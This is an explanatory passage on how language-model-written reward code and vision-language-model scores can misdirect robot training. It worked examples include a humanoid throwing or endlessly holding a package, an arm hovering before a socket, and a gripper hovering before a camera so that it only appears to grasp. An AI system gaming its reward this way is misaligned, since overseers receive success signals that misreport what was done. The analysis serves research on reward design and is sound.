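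*SEES* tested the generated checks against the benchmark's official ones on 900 recorded episodes, 50 for each of 18 tasks. The two checks agreed on 97.8% of individual states. Averaging the agreement on successful and unsuccessful states gave 98.2%, and the generated checks recognised 96.4% of the official successes. The two checks agreed on the final outcome of 95.9% of episodes. The disagreements, about 37 episodes, all came from five tasks, where they made up roughly 15% of episodes. If the 96.4% counts states, as the 98.2% does, the figures imply that nearly all the errors were missed successes rather than false ones.

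These are good results for code written from an instruction and some documentation. They show that a language model can often reconstruct an official check, but the official check only partly tests the instruction. If both functions test whether the drumstick is in the bowl, they will agree that a robot succeeded even if it dropped the drumstick in from half a metre up. An exact copy of the package check would agree with it 100% of the time and still pass every throw. The three-step rule would not help much with throws, since the box flying over the target at 3 m/s stays within range for about three steps.

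The 900 episodes also came from an existing policy that had learned from human demonstrations, not from one trained to satisfy the generated checks. Training on a check rewards a policy for reaching any state that passes, including odd ones that may be rare in the recorded episodes. *SEES* offers some reassurance, reporting that three rounds of training on generated checks raised one of the two base models' official success rate from 9.5% to 13.1% on the multi-step tasks used in the process. The generated checks therefore cannot have been so loose that training on them merely taught the robot to exploit them. But official success, again, doesn't show whether the robot became gentler or rougher.

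## How a generated reward makes the unwanted behaviour pay

One way to express the instruction for the package was a reward of 1 on delivery, minus 0.01 for every step on which the package moves without both hands on it. Under this reward, a push earns more than a throw if training discounts slightly or not at all, but the discount factor of 0.98 that Lee and colleagues used for their humanoid tasks can reverse the order. Suppose the humanoid lets go of the package at step 20 and the package arrives at step 50. With discounting, the delivery is worth 0.36 and the penalties total 0.15, so the throw earns 0.21. A push that incurs no penalties but arrives at step 150 earns only 0.05.

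The reward function in this example contains the right requirement and measures it correctly, but a robot that maximises it will throw. Generated code often has more ordinary faults too. It may omit a requirement, measure it with the wrong variable, give it too little weight, or reward a step before the robot has met the precondition for it. It may also reward being nearly finished so highly that finishing lowers the robot's total reward.

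### Discounting and the price of contact

To see how large a contact term must be, suppose a reward function gives 8 on success and no other reward. A throw succeeds at step 50 and a push at step 150.

1. The throw is worth 8 × 0.98⁵⁰ = 8 × 0.364 = 2.91.
2. The push is worth 8 × 0.98¹⁵⁰ = 8 × 0.0483 = 0.39, so it trails by 2.53.
3. Now add a bonus c for each of the 150 steps before the push succeeds, and assume that the throw earns none of it. The bonuses are worth c × (1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰) / (1 − 0.98) = 47.6c.
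4. The push overtakes the throw when 47.6c is greater than 2.53, which means that c must exceed about 0.053.

This threshold looks small next to the bonus of 8, but the calculation favours pushing because it assumes that the humanoid has its hands on the box from the first step. If both policies spend 30 steps walking to the box, and the throwing policy then holds it for 10 steps before letting go, c has to exceed about 0.127.

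The contact bonus c also has an upper limit. Delaying the success bonus of 8 by one step reduces its value by 2%, or 0.16, but the humanoid gains another c by holding the box for that step. If c is greater than 0.16, it gets the most reward by never delivering the box. The contact bonus therefore has to be between 0.127 and 0.16, which is a narrow range to get right before any robot has moved.

The range also depends on the discount factor, which is a training setting, not part of the reward code. In the simpler version of the example, a contact bonus of 0.1 makes the push the best of these behaviours at γ = 0.98. At γ = 0.999, the upper limit falls to 0.008, so the same bonus makes endless holding better than delivery. In their published prompts, Lee and colleagues ask the language model for a large, one-time reward on success but do not give it the discount factor.

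The example shows only how a plausible reward function could favour throwing. It does not establish why Eureka's humanoid threw the package, because Lee and colleagues do not print the reward function it trained on.

### A weight too small

Language models are not especially good at choosing these numbers. Zeng, Mu and Shao (2024), in *Learning Reward for Robot Skills Using Large Language Models via Self-Alignment*, describe the moonwalking robot from Yu and colleagues' demonstration, where the language model set a torso height of 0.3 m. When someone asked why, the model's output was that the value was arbitrary and should depend on the robot's design.

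Zeng and colleagues describe a simulated robot that failed to open a cabinet drawer because its reward function was poorly weighted. The function, written by GPT-4, gave a large reward for reaching the handle and a relatively small one for pulling it. An unskilled pull easily loses contact with the handle, so the policy learned to touch the handle and stay there. If, for illustration, contact earns 0.5 per step and pulling adds 0.1, one slip that loses ten steps of contact cancels the extra reward from 50 steps of pulling. Because the code contains a term for pulling, someone who reads it might reasonably conclude that it rewards opening the drawer.

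Zeng and colleagues keep the reward function's formula and adjust its weights during training. A language model ranks descriptions of recent episodes, and a program changes the weights until the reward function ranks those episodes in the same order. In the cabinet task, the language model ranked episodes higher when the drawer had moved further, so the program raised the weight on pulling. On a cube-picking task, policies trained with the original weights almost never succeeded, while those trained with the adjusted weights performed similarly to policies trained with an expert-written reward.

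This suggests that a language model can choose sensible terms and still get their weights badly wrong. But the result isn't a clean test of the final weights, because changing the weights during training also acted as a curriculum, and Zeng and colleagues caution that training on the final weights alone may not work as well. Their descriptions cover only the last step of each episode, which they acknowledge makes the method unsuitable for tasks where the path matters, such as walking in an S shape. The method could correct the weight on pulling a drawer, but it would not help distinguish a push from a throw that ends in the same place.

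### Reading the package reward

Lee and colleagues print the first reward function that their system, Reward Design Agent (RDA), produced for the package task. RDA uses the vision-language model GPT-5 to write reward code, watch the trained robot and revise the code. The printed function has eleven dense terms, each scaled to between 0 and 1 and then multiplied by a weight. The weights add up to 1.10. Success adds a reward of 8 and ends the episode.

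The numbers in the table below come from working through the printed formulas, not from a training run. They describe a humanoid that has moved the box to 0.11 m from the target, a centimetre too far to pass the success check. It stands upright behind the box with its arms at its sides and its torso and pelvis about 1 m above the ground.

| What the term rewards | Weight | Earned per step while waiting |
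|---|---|---|
| Torso upright | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Pelvis at a height of 1.65 m | 0.15 | 0.00 |
| Torso near a point behind the box | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Torso on the far side of the box from the target | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Hands on the rear face of the box | 0.15 | 0.00 |
| Torso, box and target in line | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Box close to the target | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| Box moving towards the target | 0.10 | 0.00 |
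| Box moving at about 0.4 m/s | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| Box not rotating | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Box slow and near the target | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Total | 1.10 | 0.59 |

The humanoid earns a reward of about 0.59 for each step it waits, and postponing the success bonus loses it only about 0.16 per step, so it is better off waiting. At a discount factor of 0.98, a long series of equal rewards is worth 50 times one of them, so waiting for the rest of the episode is worth about 30. Finishing immediately is worth 8.6, including the dense reward for that step. With both hands well placed on the box, the humanoid earns about 0.7 per step and waiting is worth about 35, roughly four times as much as finishing.

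If the humanoid stops the box half a metre from the target instead of at the edge of the success zone, waiting is still worth about 27, because the reward's closeness term changes very slowly with distance.

A throw scores poorly under this reward because it ends the episode early and forgoes the remaining dense rewards. Discounting encourages the robot to collect the final bonus quickly, but the dense terms encourage delay and are much stronger in this case. Adding large per-step rewards to correct a reward function that favours throwing can therefore easily overcorrect.

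#### Height and crouching

The term for pelvis height appears to use the wrong body part. It compares the height of the pelvis with ROBOT_STAND_HEIGHT, a constant of 1.65 m that looks like the height of a standing robot's head. For other simulated humanoids, ManiSkill's *Source code for mani_skill.envs.tasks.control.humanoid* compares such a constant with head height, and MotrixLab's *3D Humanoid Robot* requires the head to reach 95% of the standing height but the pelvis only 60%.

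If the same 60% applies here, the pelvis of a standing humanoid is about 0.99 m high. The reward term is exp(−(error / 0.2)²), so an error of 0.66 m gives about 0.00002. Standing straighter or squatting hardly changes that number. But if the humanoid stood on the 0.8 m box, its pelvis would be at 1.79 m and the term would rise to about 0.6.

Because that term has almost no effect, other terms make crouching worthwhile. The approach term measures the three-dimensional distance between the torso and a point behind the box, only 0.4 m above the ground. Lowering the torso from 1 m to 0.6 m earns the humanoid an extra 0.025 per step. The contact term also measures distance from the centre height of the box. Two hands touching the rear face at a height of 0.7 m, each 15 cm to the side of the centre, score about 0.07. At 0.4 m they score about 0.61, which adds another 0.08 per step after weighting.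 A tall humanoid will probably have to bend or squat to get its hands that low. The torso term discourages bending forward but does not penalise squatting with the torso upright.

#### Terms without a gate

A reward function can make a reward term depend on a requirement by multiplying the two together, which engineers call a *gate*. The printed code gates the two terms for moving the box, so they give little reward unless the hands are in place and the humanoid is behind the box. It does not gate the terms for closeness to the target, stopping near it and avoiding rotation. The humanoid therefore gets as much reward for closeness when it throws the box as when it pushes it, and it gets the full reward for avoiding rotation even if it has not touched the box.

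Even where the reward has a gate, the gate averages the two hands' scores, so one well-placed hand opens it halfway. RDA later based the gate on the lower score and also applied it to the closeness term.

Gating a reward term on contact also has a drawback. A robot that hasn't yet touched the box gets almost no reward from that term, so the term can't guide its hands to the box. Lee and colleagues' instructions to the vision-language model list gating among the possible reasons for poor performance. Ungated terms reward the robot even without contact, which is useful early in training but risky later.

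The reward has no term for some requirements. Under the instruction, the humanoid must regulate the force of its push, but no term measures force. The closest is a small reward for moving the box at about 0.4 m/s. No term checks whether the box stays on the floor either, so only the other terms can discourage lifting and throwing.

#### Comparison with the logged run

After the code, Lee and colleagues print the run described in the previous section, in which the humanoid stopped the box just short of success. The run looks a lot like what these incentives favour. The humanoid was crouching by step 25 and kept the box nearly still from step 312 until the 500-step limit.

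However, the log is not enough to confirm this reading of the code. The caption attributes the run to a policy trained on the initial reward function, but the log uses different names for the reward terms and includes a term for the direction of the box's velocity, which the printed code lacks. The run may therefore come from another candidate. The humanoid may also have been unable to nudge the box the last few centimetres, regardless of the reward for waiting. Other policies from RDA's search on this task delivered the package every time, so the reward for waiting evidently did not prevent all of them from finishing.

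### Waiting in front of the socket

The same pattern appears in PlugCharger, the charger-insertion task. In the run that Lee and colleagues describe, the arm grasped the charger by step 8 and held it in front of the receptacle from about step 14 until the episode ended at step 200. The position score stayed at about 0.72, and the charger's angle was nearly perfect. According to the vision-language model's analysis, the reward had flattened out near the opening, so pushing further earned little extra reward.

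The printed reward for this task supports that diagnosis. Its main distance term is 2 exp(−d / 0.05), where d is the distance to the goal in metres. Moving the charger from 1 cm away to 5 mm away, just close enough to pass the position test, raises this term by only 0.17. The arm already receives about 4 per step for its grip and for the charger's position and angle, and a clumsy push could lose some of that.

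Whether hovering gives the most reward depends on whether success ends the episode, which the printed environment code does not make clear. If it does, the arm gets its bonus of 8 only once, whereas hovering indefinitely at 4 per step adds up to 80 with Lee and colleagues' discount factor of 0.95 for these tasks. If the episode continues, the arm gets 8 again on every step that the charger stays in the receptacle, so insertion gives far more reward than hovering. In that case, the arm hovered because it had not learned to move the last centimetre during training.

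RDA's revised reward added a term that rises sharply over the final centimetre if the arm has gripped and aligned the charger. Covering the same 5 mm now adds about 0.48 more per step from this term alone. The new term would help under either explanation, though it might not be enough if success ends the episode. The example has the same problem as the package log, because the analysis mentions a success bonus of 10 but the printed code has 8.

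Hovering is ordinary reward hacking, or else a failure to learn the last movement, and either way the missing success gives it away.

*Potential-based shaping*, known since the 1990s, is a partial remedy. Each state has a score Φ, such as its closeness to the goal, and the robot receives γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) when it moves from state s to state s′. It is rewarded for getting closer and loses (1 − γ)Φ on every step it stays where it is. Over a whole episode, the discounted shaping rewards add up to −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state, as long as Φ is zero at the end. Every policy with the same starting state therefore gets the same total from the shaping.

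*When LLM Reward Design Fails* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this method with the rewards that language models usually write, which lack that guarantee. It notes that a reward repeated at each step can favour longer episodes or a delayed finish.

Potential-based shaping would remove the incentive to hover, but it would not stop the throw. It preserves the underlying reward's ranking of policies, and in the earlier calculation the throw scores 2.53 more than the push under that reward. A term for how the robot should move has to change which policy is best, which potential-based shaping cannot do.

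### What a study of failed rewards found

Wang and colleagues looked at a larger set of generated rewards, mostly for small grid worlds. In one of these, DoorKey-8×8, an agent has to find a key, open a door and reach a goal. It normally receives a reward only at the end, so Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote extra rewards to help it learn. The grid-world tasks have sparse rewards and clear intermediate steps, and reaching the goal is essentially the whole instruction. They are therefore useful for studying how generated code prevents an agent from finishing, but of little use for studying a robot that finishes in the wrong way.

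Without extra rewards, agents succeeded in 2.3% of DoorKey episodes. With a reward function written in a single attempt, the average rose to 58.3%, but the standard deviation across ten runs was 47.3 percentage points. Wang and colleagues trained agents on every combination of five reward functions and five random seeds to separate the effect of the reward function from chance in training. The choice of reward function accounted for an estimated 96% of the variation (interval 66% to 100%). For Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the estimate was only 7%, so better reward code would not necessarily have helped there.

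Their qualitative audit found two recurring faults and a rarer one.

- *Reward flooding* means that payments on every step drown out the reward for completing the task. One function paid 0.02 for each step forward, and the agent learned to walk in circles. It succeeded about 5% of the time. With the study's discount factor of 0.99, walking forward indefinitely is worth up to 2, twice as much as an immediate reward of 1 for reaching the goal.
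- *Semantic or API misunderstanding* means that the code misinterprets the environment. For example, it may treat an action number as a direction of movement when the action only turns the agent around, or it may read a variable that the interface does not document.
- *Weak shaping* means that the extra rewards are too small to guide the agent. It was rare, and Wang and colleagues found it hard to distinguish from a failure of the training algorithm.

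Flooding is closely related to the plateau in the package reward. In another DoorKey run, the first reward function gave 0.2 for picking up the key, 0.25 for opening the door and 0.01 for every step spent holding the key. Over a long episode, the reward for holding the key can add up to 1, four times the reward for opening the door. Success in the short trial run was 29%. The language model then replaced this reward with one for making progress across the grid, and success in the next trial rose to 67%.

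Misunderstandings of the interface were easier to prevent. When Wang and colleagues gave the language models a complete description of the actions and variables, none of the reward functions they evaluated used an invalid action or an undocumented field. But an automatic check for such errors would not have caught the pelvis term in the package reward, because the pelvis height and the standing height both exist in the environment code and the mistake lies in comparing them.

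Wang and colleagues then used the list of faults to repair rewards. After each short trial, the program sent the language model its previous code, the results and warnings about likely faults. The success rate reached 97.6% on DoorKey. On KeyCorridor, a harder task, it rose from 31.2% with a single attempt to 86.7% with repairs.

| Information sent for revision | DoorKey-8×8 | KeyCorridor |
|---|---|---|
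| Results only | 68.6% | 11.5% |
| Results and a general list of faults | 87.6% | 70.7% |
| Results, the list and a diagnosis of the run | 97.6% | 86.7% |

The general list seems to account for much of the improvement. The additional gain from diagnosing each run could not be distinguished from chance. In a stricter comparison, the first attempt received the same interface description and warnings as the revisions. Across two tasks and three language models, including the much stronger Claude Opus 5, none of the six differences between first attempts and revised rewards was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Telling a language model in advance not to reward every step may therefore be nearly as useful as catching the mistake later, at least in grid worlds.

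The program warns of reward hacking when the average reward is above 0.5 and the success rate is below 20%. This rule was wrongly triggered on running tasks, which have no success signal and always record a success rate of zero. The program issued the warning after every trial, and the language model responded by removing useful terms from the reward. In the grid worlds, the rule can identify an agent that walks in circles, but it would not flag the humanoid that throws the package, because its success rate is high.

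## When a vision-language model's score is the reward

A vision-language model can supply the reward without any reward code, by scoring how well camera images of the robot match the instruction. This avoids some of the faults found in generated code, such as a badly chosen weight for pulling a handle or a pelvis height compared with the wrong constant. It also works on a real robot, where no simulator reports the position of the package. But the reward depends on how well the model interprets images, and if the model gives a failure a high score, training can make that failure more common.

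### From images to a score

The simplest method compares an image with a sentence. A model such as CLIP, which learned from pictures and their captions, turns each into a vector, and an image and a sentence that belong together get vectors pointing in similar directions. Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, used the cosine of the angle between the two vectors as the reward:

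r(o, ℓ) = E(o) · T(ℓ) / (‖E(o)‖ ‖T(ℓ)‖)

Here o is the image, ℓ is the sentence, and E and T are the parts of the model that encode images and text. Much of this similarity has nothing to do with the task, because any picture of a humanoid somewhat resembles "a humanoid robot kneeling". Rocamonde and colleagues therefore added a baseline sentence such as "a humanoid robot". If s, g and b are the vectors for the image, the goal and the baseline, each scaled to length 1, the reward becomes

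r = 1 − ½ ‖αp + (1 − α)s − g‖²,

where p is the projection of s onto the line through b and g. With α = 0 this is the cosine again. As α rises towards 1, the reward ignores more of whatever in the image does not distinguish the goal from the baseline.

Another method uses comparisons. In *RL-VLM-F* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2024), a vision-language model receives two images and picks the one closer to the goal. A smaller network then learns a reward r that reproduces these choices, usually by fitting

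P(A preferred to B) = e^(r(A)) / (e^(r(A)) + e^(r(B))).

A difference of 1 in reward corresponds to a 73% chance that the option with the higher reward is preferred. The robot trains on the smaller network, which takes much less compute to run at every step.

Researchers can also just ask the model for a score. Du, Konyushkova and colleagues (2023) asked whether an attempt at a task had succeeded. Ma, Hejna and colleagues (2024) asked for a completion percentage for each frame of a video, and shuffled the frames so that the model could not just give later ones higher percentages.

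### Reward models trained on robot video

Several recent systems use models trained specifically on robot videos to give direct scores. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) trained two such models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters. The models score each episode from 1 to 5. A score of 1 means the final state shows no relevant change, and 5 means it meets every requirement.

Robot datasets contain mostly successes, so Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues turned successes into failures. They kept a video and changed its instruction, or cut the video off before the robot had finished. Without these artificial failures, the smaller model's average error on their benchmark rose from 0.85 to 1.45 points. The larger model had the lowest error of the 22 models they tested, at 0.67, compared with 0.81 for GPT-5 and 0.91 for Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, which Google had trained for robotics.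 They then used three sources of reward to train a real robot arm:

| Source of reward | Success at moving a toy monkey | Success at opening a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Human | 75% | 90% |

Each percentage comes from only 20 trials, so the gap between 80% and 90% is two trials. Still, the ranking fits the simulated experiments, in which more accurate reward models produced more successful policies (correlation 0.83).

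Other recent reward models include Robometer (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026), which estimates the probability of success from video frames, and the system in *Large Reward Models* (2026), which generates rewards while the robot trains.

These scores can depend on the instruction's wording. Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)*, gave models the same recordings with different wordings of the same goal. When the rewording only swapped in synonyms, GPT-5.1 gave 15% of recordings both a failing score (1 or 2) and a passing one (4 or 5). The figure was 30% when the rewording described the desired result instead of the action, or the reverse. For RoboReward 8B, the figures were 3% and 11%. A robot usually trains with one fixed wording, so it would not receive contradictory scores, but an accidental choice of words could determine which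 behaviour it learns.

### Why rare errors become common behaviour

An average error treats all recordings alike, but training does not. It makes highly scored behaviour more frequent, including failures that the model wrongly scores as successes, which are its *false positives*. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, explain this with a standard result about training that maximises reward but penalises the policy for moving away from its initial behaviour. If π₀(τ) is the initial probability of a trajectory τ, r(τ) its reward, and β the strength of the penalty, the best new policy satisfies

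π(τ) ∝ π₀(τ) e^(r(τ)/β).

Suppose that an untrained robot succeeds in 10 of 1,000 episodes. The model gives a reward of 1 to all 10 successes and to 20 of the failures, a false-positive rate of about 2%. It gives 0 to the other 970 episodes. If e^(1/β) = 100, the successes, false positives and remaining failures have weights of 1,000, 2,000 and 970. After training, the robot succeeds in 25% of episodes and produces false positives in 50%.

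Missing some successes does less damage than false positives do. If the model has no false positives but recognises only 5 of the 10 successes, the same formula gives a success rate of 34%. If the robot never succeeds at the start, its success rate under the formula stays at zero, and false positives are the only highly rewarded behaviour that can become more common. Real training can also discover new behaviour, including false positives that the initial policy never produced.

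Which errors the scoring model makes also matters. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) studied language models trained on automatically checked answers. Two corrections that removed the same number of errors from the checker produced language models whose true accuracy differed by up to 38 percentage points.

### The nut that never reached the peg

*From Demonstrations to Rewards* (Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues, 2026) gives a clear example of this kind of failure in Assemble-Nut, a task where a simulated robot arm has to pick up a nut and place it on a peg. At every step, the vision-language model Qwen3-VL received video of the episode so far and returned 1 for success or 0 for failure. The predicted reward rose during training, but true success stayed at zero. The model often returned 1 before the nut was on the peg, sometimes while the arm was still picking it up.

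Gumbsch and colleagues tested the model beforehand on clips from three expert demonstrations. It passed 5.3% of the clips in which the task was unfinished, a false-positive rate that did not look alarming, but only 0.6% of those in which the task was complete. It was therefore about nine times as likely to reward an unfinished task as a finished one.

Their remedy, Demo2Reward, changes the instruction given to the reward model and leaves the model itself alone:

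1. A person or a scripted controller provides a few successful demonstrations. The simulated tasks used three and the real-robot task used ten for this step.
2. A program cuts each demonstration into clips of every length and labels each clip as finished or unfinished.
3. A second vision-language model receives the current instruction, its error rates and some of the misjudged clips, and writes a new instruction.
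4. The program keeps the new instruction if it improves the share of unfinished clips correctly rejected plus 0.01 times the share of finished clips correctly accepted.
5. After 100 attempts, the search ends. The program runs ten such searches and uses the best instruction from any of them.

Because of the 0.01 weight, false positives lower the score far more than missed successes do. An instruction that makes the model reject everything therefore scores 1.00, better than the original Assemble-Nut instruction at about 0.95. This is one reason for running several searches. The final instruction described the nut and the peg by colour and shape and required no visible gap between them. On the demonstration clips, false positives fell from 5.3% to zero, and the share of finished clips accepted rose from 0.6% to 14.9%.

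These are the same clips that guided the search, so the zero may not hold for new behaviour. The training results are better evidence. Across four simulated tasks, including Assemble-Nut, Gumbsch and colleagues report gains in success rate of up to 40%, with rewards given only at the end of each episode. When a real arm had to put a lid on a pot, its success rate after about 100 episodes was 20% higher than with the original instruction and similar to the rate from training on the true success signal. Training on RoboReward's scores did not produce useful policies on the simulated tasks. Gumbsch and colleagues suspect that RoboReward, which was trained on real-world video, transferred poorly to simulation.

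Assemble-Nut is a missed goal, not a misaligned success, so the true success rate exposes the problem.

### When the camera hides the mistake

A single camera image contains limited information about depth. Every point along a given line of sight from the camera appears at the same spot in the image, so a gripper well in front of a target can look like it is touching it.

A student project at Stanford University tested how this affects a simulated robot arm, which had to move its gripper to a red target. The vision-language model Gemma-3 supplied the reward from images. Before training, the students compared the model's rewards with how close the gripper actually was to the target. The correlation was 0.6 when the gripper and target were separated sideways in the image, but −0.2 when they were separated along the camera's line of sight. After training, more than 80% of the gripper's final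 positions lay in a narrow corridor along that line, and only 7% of episodes ended within the required distance of the target.

The students then trained with two cameras, using a front view in half of the parallel simulations and a side view in the other half. The success rate rose to 41%, and 95% of episodes ended fairly near the target. Varying the camera position helped a lot, but the arm still missed in most episodes. The experiment covered only one task and one reward model.

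People can make the same mistake. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained robots on human comparisons of short video clips, and one simulated gripper learned to hover between the camera and an object so that it only appeared to grasp the object. A better vision-language model would not necessarily solve this problem, because the image may not contain the information it needs.

Both camera cases are also missed goals. The Stanford arm usually did not reach its target, and the gripper did not hold the object.

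### When success and failure rise together

Failures in the drawer experiments by Luo and colleagues are harder to diagnose from a success rate. The researchers instructed a robot arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet and trained it in simulation on different rewards. Before training, the arm succeeded in 17.2% of episodes and opened the upper drawer instead in 14.1%. The table shows the changes after training, in percentage points.

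| Training reward | Middle drawer opened | Upper drawer opened instead | Both opened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 | +4.8 |
| RoboReward 8B | +5.9 | +11.6 | +3.1 |
| Simulator's measure of the middle drawer | +13.9 | +1.6 | +3.4 |
| Re-rendered Robometer (explained below) | +14.1 | +1.9 | +2.8 |

The success rate rose under both vision-language models, so someone watching only that number would think training was going well. The effect also appeared when Luo and colleagues transferred the policies to a real arm. Training on Robometer made the robot open the wrong drawer more often, in 24.2% of trials, up from 8.3%.

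Robometer also looked accurate beforehand, scoring a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure 85% of the time. But most failures involved little movement and were easy to recognise. When the failure was an opened upper drawer, Robometer scored the success higher only 54% of the time. These failures averaged 0.61, almost as high as the 0.64 for successes and far above the overall average of 0.32. According to the formula above, any outcome that scores above average should become more common, at least early in training.

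This suggests a check that developers can run before training. They record the initial policy, label each episode, and compare the average score of each type of failure with that of the episodes it could replace. In all nine of their studies, Luo and colleagues correctly predicted whether wrong-object failures would increase, and they made seven of the predictions before training. However, the check covers only types of failure that the initial policy already produces and that someone has thought to label.

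Their fix uses the simulator. After each episode, a program puts the objects that the instruction does not mention back where they started, renders the images again and gives them to Robometer. If the arm opened only the upper drawer, and the instruction did not mention that drawer, the new images show it closed.

Opening only the upper drawer is a missed goal, while opening both is a possible misaligned success, because the robot passes the success check but also does something nobody asked for. The last column of the table is all episodes in which the upper drawer opened, minus the wrong-drawer failures. This figure rises under every reward, including the simulator's own measure, and the differences are small and may be due to chance. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that visual rewards can increase missed goals, but weak evidence that they produce more misaligned successes than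 a success check does.

The repair can't help with the last column, because putting the upper drawer back before scoring hides the side effect that makes the success questionable. Luo and colleagues also tried giving no reward whenever an unmentioned object moved, but this failed on the drawer task because successful attempts often nudged the other drawers.

### Could a visual reward capture manner?

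A video can show a package flying through the air even if nobody has written a reward term for contact. Visual rewards may therefore work better than code for gait, posture and other things that are easier to recognise than to define. Rocamonde and colleagues provide some support for this, since their simulated humanoids learned five of eight poses, including kneeling and the splits, from one-sentence descriptions. But a pose can be recognised from a single image, which isn't enough to tell whether a robot is pushing gently.

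Current reward models often receive too few frames to judge how the robot moved. Luo and colleagues gave Robometer eight frames per episode, and Gumbsch and colleagues gave their model five. Suppose the humanoid from the earlier example throws the package at step 20 and it lands at the target at step 50, but the recording continues to step 500. If the model receives eight evenly spaced frames, the first two are from steps 0 and 71. One frame shows the package at the start, seven show it at the target, and none shows the throw. If the recording stopped when the package landed, some frames would show it in flight, but Gumbsch and colleagues deliberately avoided ending episodes early because doing so can reveal the true success signal to the learner.

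Adding frames does not always solve the problem either. When Gumbsch and colleagues gave their model the full video, the resulting policies performed worse than those trained with five frames.

The scoring instructions can also exclude how the robot reached the goal. RoboReward prompts the model to "judge only the final state", so a package that was thrown but came to rest on the target could receive a 5. Several instructions found by Demo2Reward tell the model to ignore motion, and one for pushing a mug under a coffee machine adds that "only the final frame matters". This is predictable because Demo2Reward optimises its instructions against success labels, which details about the movement do not help to predict.

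Some requirements about how the robot performs a task can still be checked in the final frame. For the task of pulling a box with a stick, the optimised instruction requires the gripper to be holding the stick and the stick to be touching the box in that frame. A robot that moved the box with its arm and ignored the stick would fail this requirement. The final frame does not show whether the robot pulled smoothly, and force may not be visible anywhere in the video.

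Current models may also fail to connect the details of an instruction with the details of a video. When Luo and colleagues changed the instruction to name the upper drawer, Robometer still gave higher scores to episodes in which the robot had opened the middle one. A model that fails to account for which drawer the instruction names may well also fail to account for the word "gently".

A direct test would compare scores for videos that end in the same state but differ in manner, or score the same video with and without a word such as "slowly" in the instruction. Jeung and colleagues wanted to test whether equivalent instructions received equal scores, so they removed rewordings that changed such modifiers. Their results therefore don't show whether a change in manner would change the score when it should.

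When vision-language models evaluate finished policies, they can give low ratings to attempts that reach the goal but are badly executed, as they did in the package task. Using the same rating as a reward would be a harder test, because training would reinforce any throw that the model scored as a push.

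## An experiment that scored success and instruction alignment separately

The Reward Design Agent (RDA), which wrote the package reward with eleven dense terms, trains the robot on a reward written in ordinary code, not on a vision-language model's score. Between rounds of training, a vision-language model analyses videos of the robot, and its analysis determines which reward function RDA keeps and what RDA changes next. To test the system, Lee and colleagues graded each finished policy with the benchmark's success check and had a second vision-language model compare videos of the robot with the instruction. Having both grades for every task allows a direct check for misaligned success.

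### From an instruction to a revised reward

RDA starts from the instruction, the simulator's environment code and an image of the scene.

1. GPT-5 divides the instruction into subtasks. The package task has seven, from standing upright to stopping the box within 0.1 m of the target.
2. It writes several candidate reward functions, each with terms for the subtasks.
3. A standard reinforcement-learning algorithm trains a policy on each candidate.
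4. The program records three episodes per policy. GPT-5 scores every subtask in each episode as 0, 0.5 or 1 and explains the score.
5. The program averages these scores and keeps the candidate with the highest average.
6. GPT-5 rewords one subtask if necessary, then revises the winning reward function to correct the faults it found.

After five rounds, RDA returns the best reward function found in any round. Humanoid tasks have eight candidates per round, so one search trains 40 policies and produces 120 episodes to analyse. The search takes 240 to 360 GPU-hours.

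The important difference from Eureka is in step 5, where the average subtask score replaces the success rate. In the logged package run, where the humanoid leaned on the box and stopped just short of the target, the seven scores average 0.64. A second humanoid that threw the box onto the target might get full marks for standing, approaching, lining up and the final position, half a mark for its hands, and nothing for the two pushing subtasks, also averaging 0.64. A third that pushed perfectly with both hands but stopped a little short would get 0.93. Selection by success rate would keep the reward function that produced the throw, while RDA would keep the one that produced the careful push.

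Reaching the target counts for only a seventh of the score, so RDA can give a higher score to a robot that does everything else but never reaches the target.

Partial credit also helps compare candidates when none succeeds. The arm that hovered in front of the socket in PlugCharger scored 1, 1, 1, 0.5 and 0 on its five subtasks, an average of 0.7. An arm that only reached the charger would average 0.2, although both would have a success rate of zero.

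### From a leaning torso to a two-hand gate

Lee and colleagues trace one correction on the package task from the video to the code. The humanoid had learned to push by leaning its torso on the box. GPT-5 gave a score of 0.5 for the subtask of placing both hands firmly on the rear face and described the hand contact as intermittent and uneven. It also cited the logged contact reward, which was only 0.14 at step 35 and 0.25 at step 40.

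GPT-5 attributed the leaning to the rewards for moving the box, which had outweighed the reward for contact. It reworded the subtask to require both palms to stay flat against the rear face. The revised code made the rewards for forward motion and for closeness to the target depend on the lower of the two hands' contact scores. It also gave contact more weight and forward speed less.

In the revised code, a hand's score is roughly e^(−5d), where d is its distance in metres from the centre of the rear face. If one hand is at the centre and the other is 60 cm away, their scores are about 0.98 and 0.05. Their average, 0.52, would leave about half of the reward for forward motion, but the code uses the lower score, which leaves only 5%.

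The correction is still imperfect. Two hands at the right height, each 15 cm to the side of the centre, score only 0.46. Raising them by 30 cm lowers this to 0.18, so the reward still favours crouching for a tall humanoid. GPT-5 had also marked the robot down for crouching, but RDA rewords at most one subtask per round. The video analysis identified a fault that averages could easily have hidden, but the repair had to use the same position variables as the original reward. Because the code measures only where the hands are, a humanoid can still collect the reward by resting both hands on the box while pushing with its torso.

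The published PlugCharger example is less useful as evidence of misaligned success, because the logged episode never passed the success check. It is also hard to see how the diagnosis led to the repair. The revision notes describe reducing a coefficient from 200 to 20, but the coefficient in the printed initial reward is already 20.

### The design of the comparison

Lee and colleagues used 12 tabletop tasks from ManiSkill, such as stacking cubes and inserting a peg, and four tasks from HumanoidBench. In the humanoid tasks, the robot has to push an object, deliver the package, go through a door or make a basketball shot. They compared policies trained on four kinds of reward:

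- rewards from RDA
- rewards from their own implementation of Eureka, which used GPT-5, the same instructions and the same training budget
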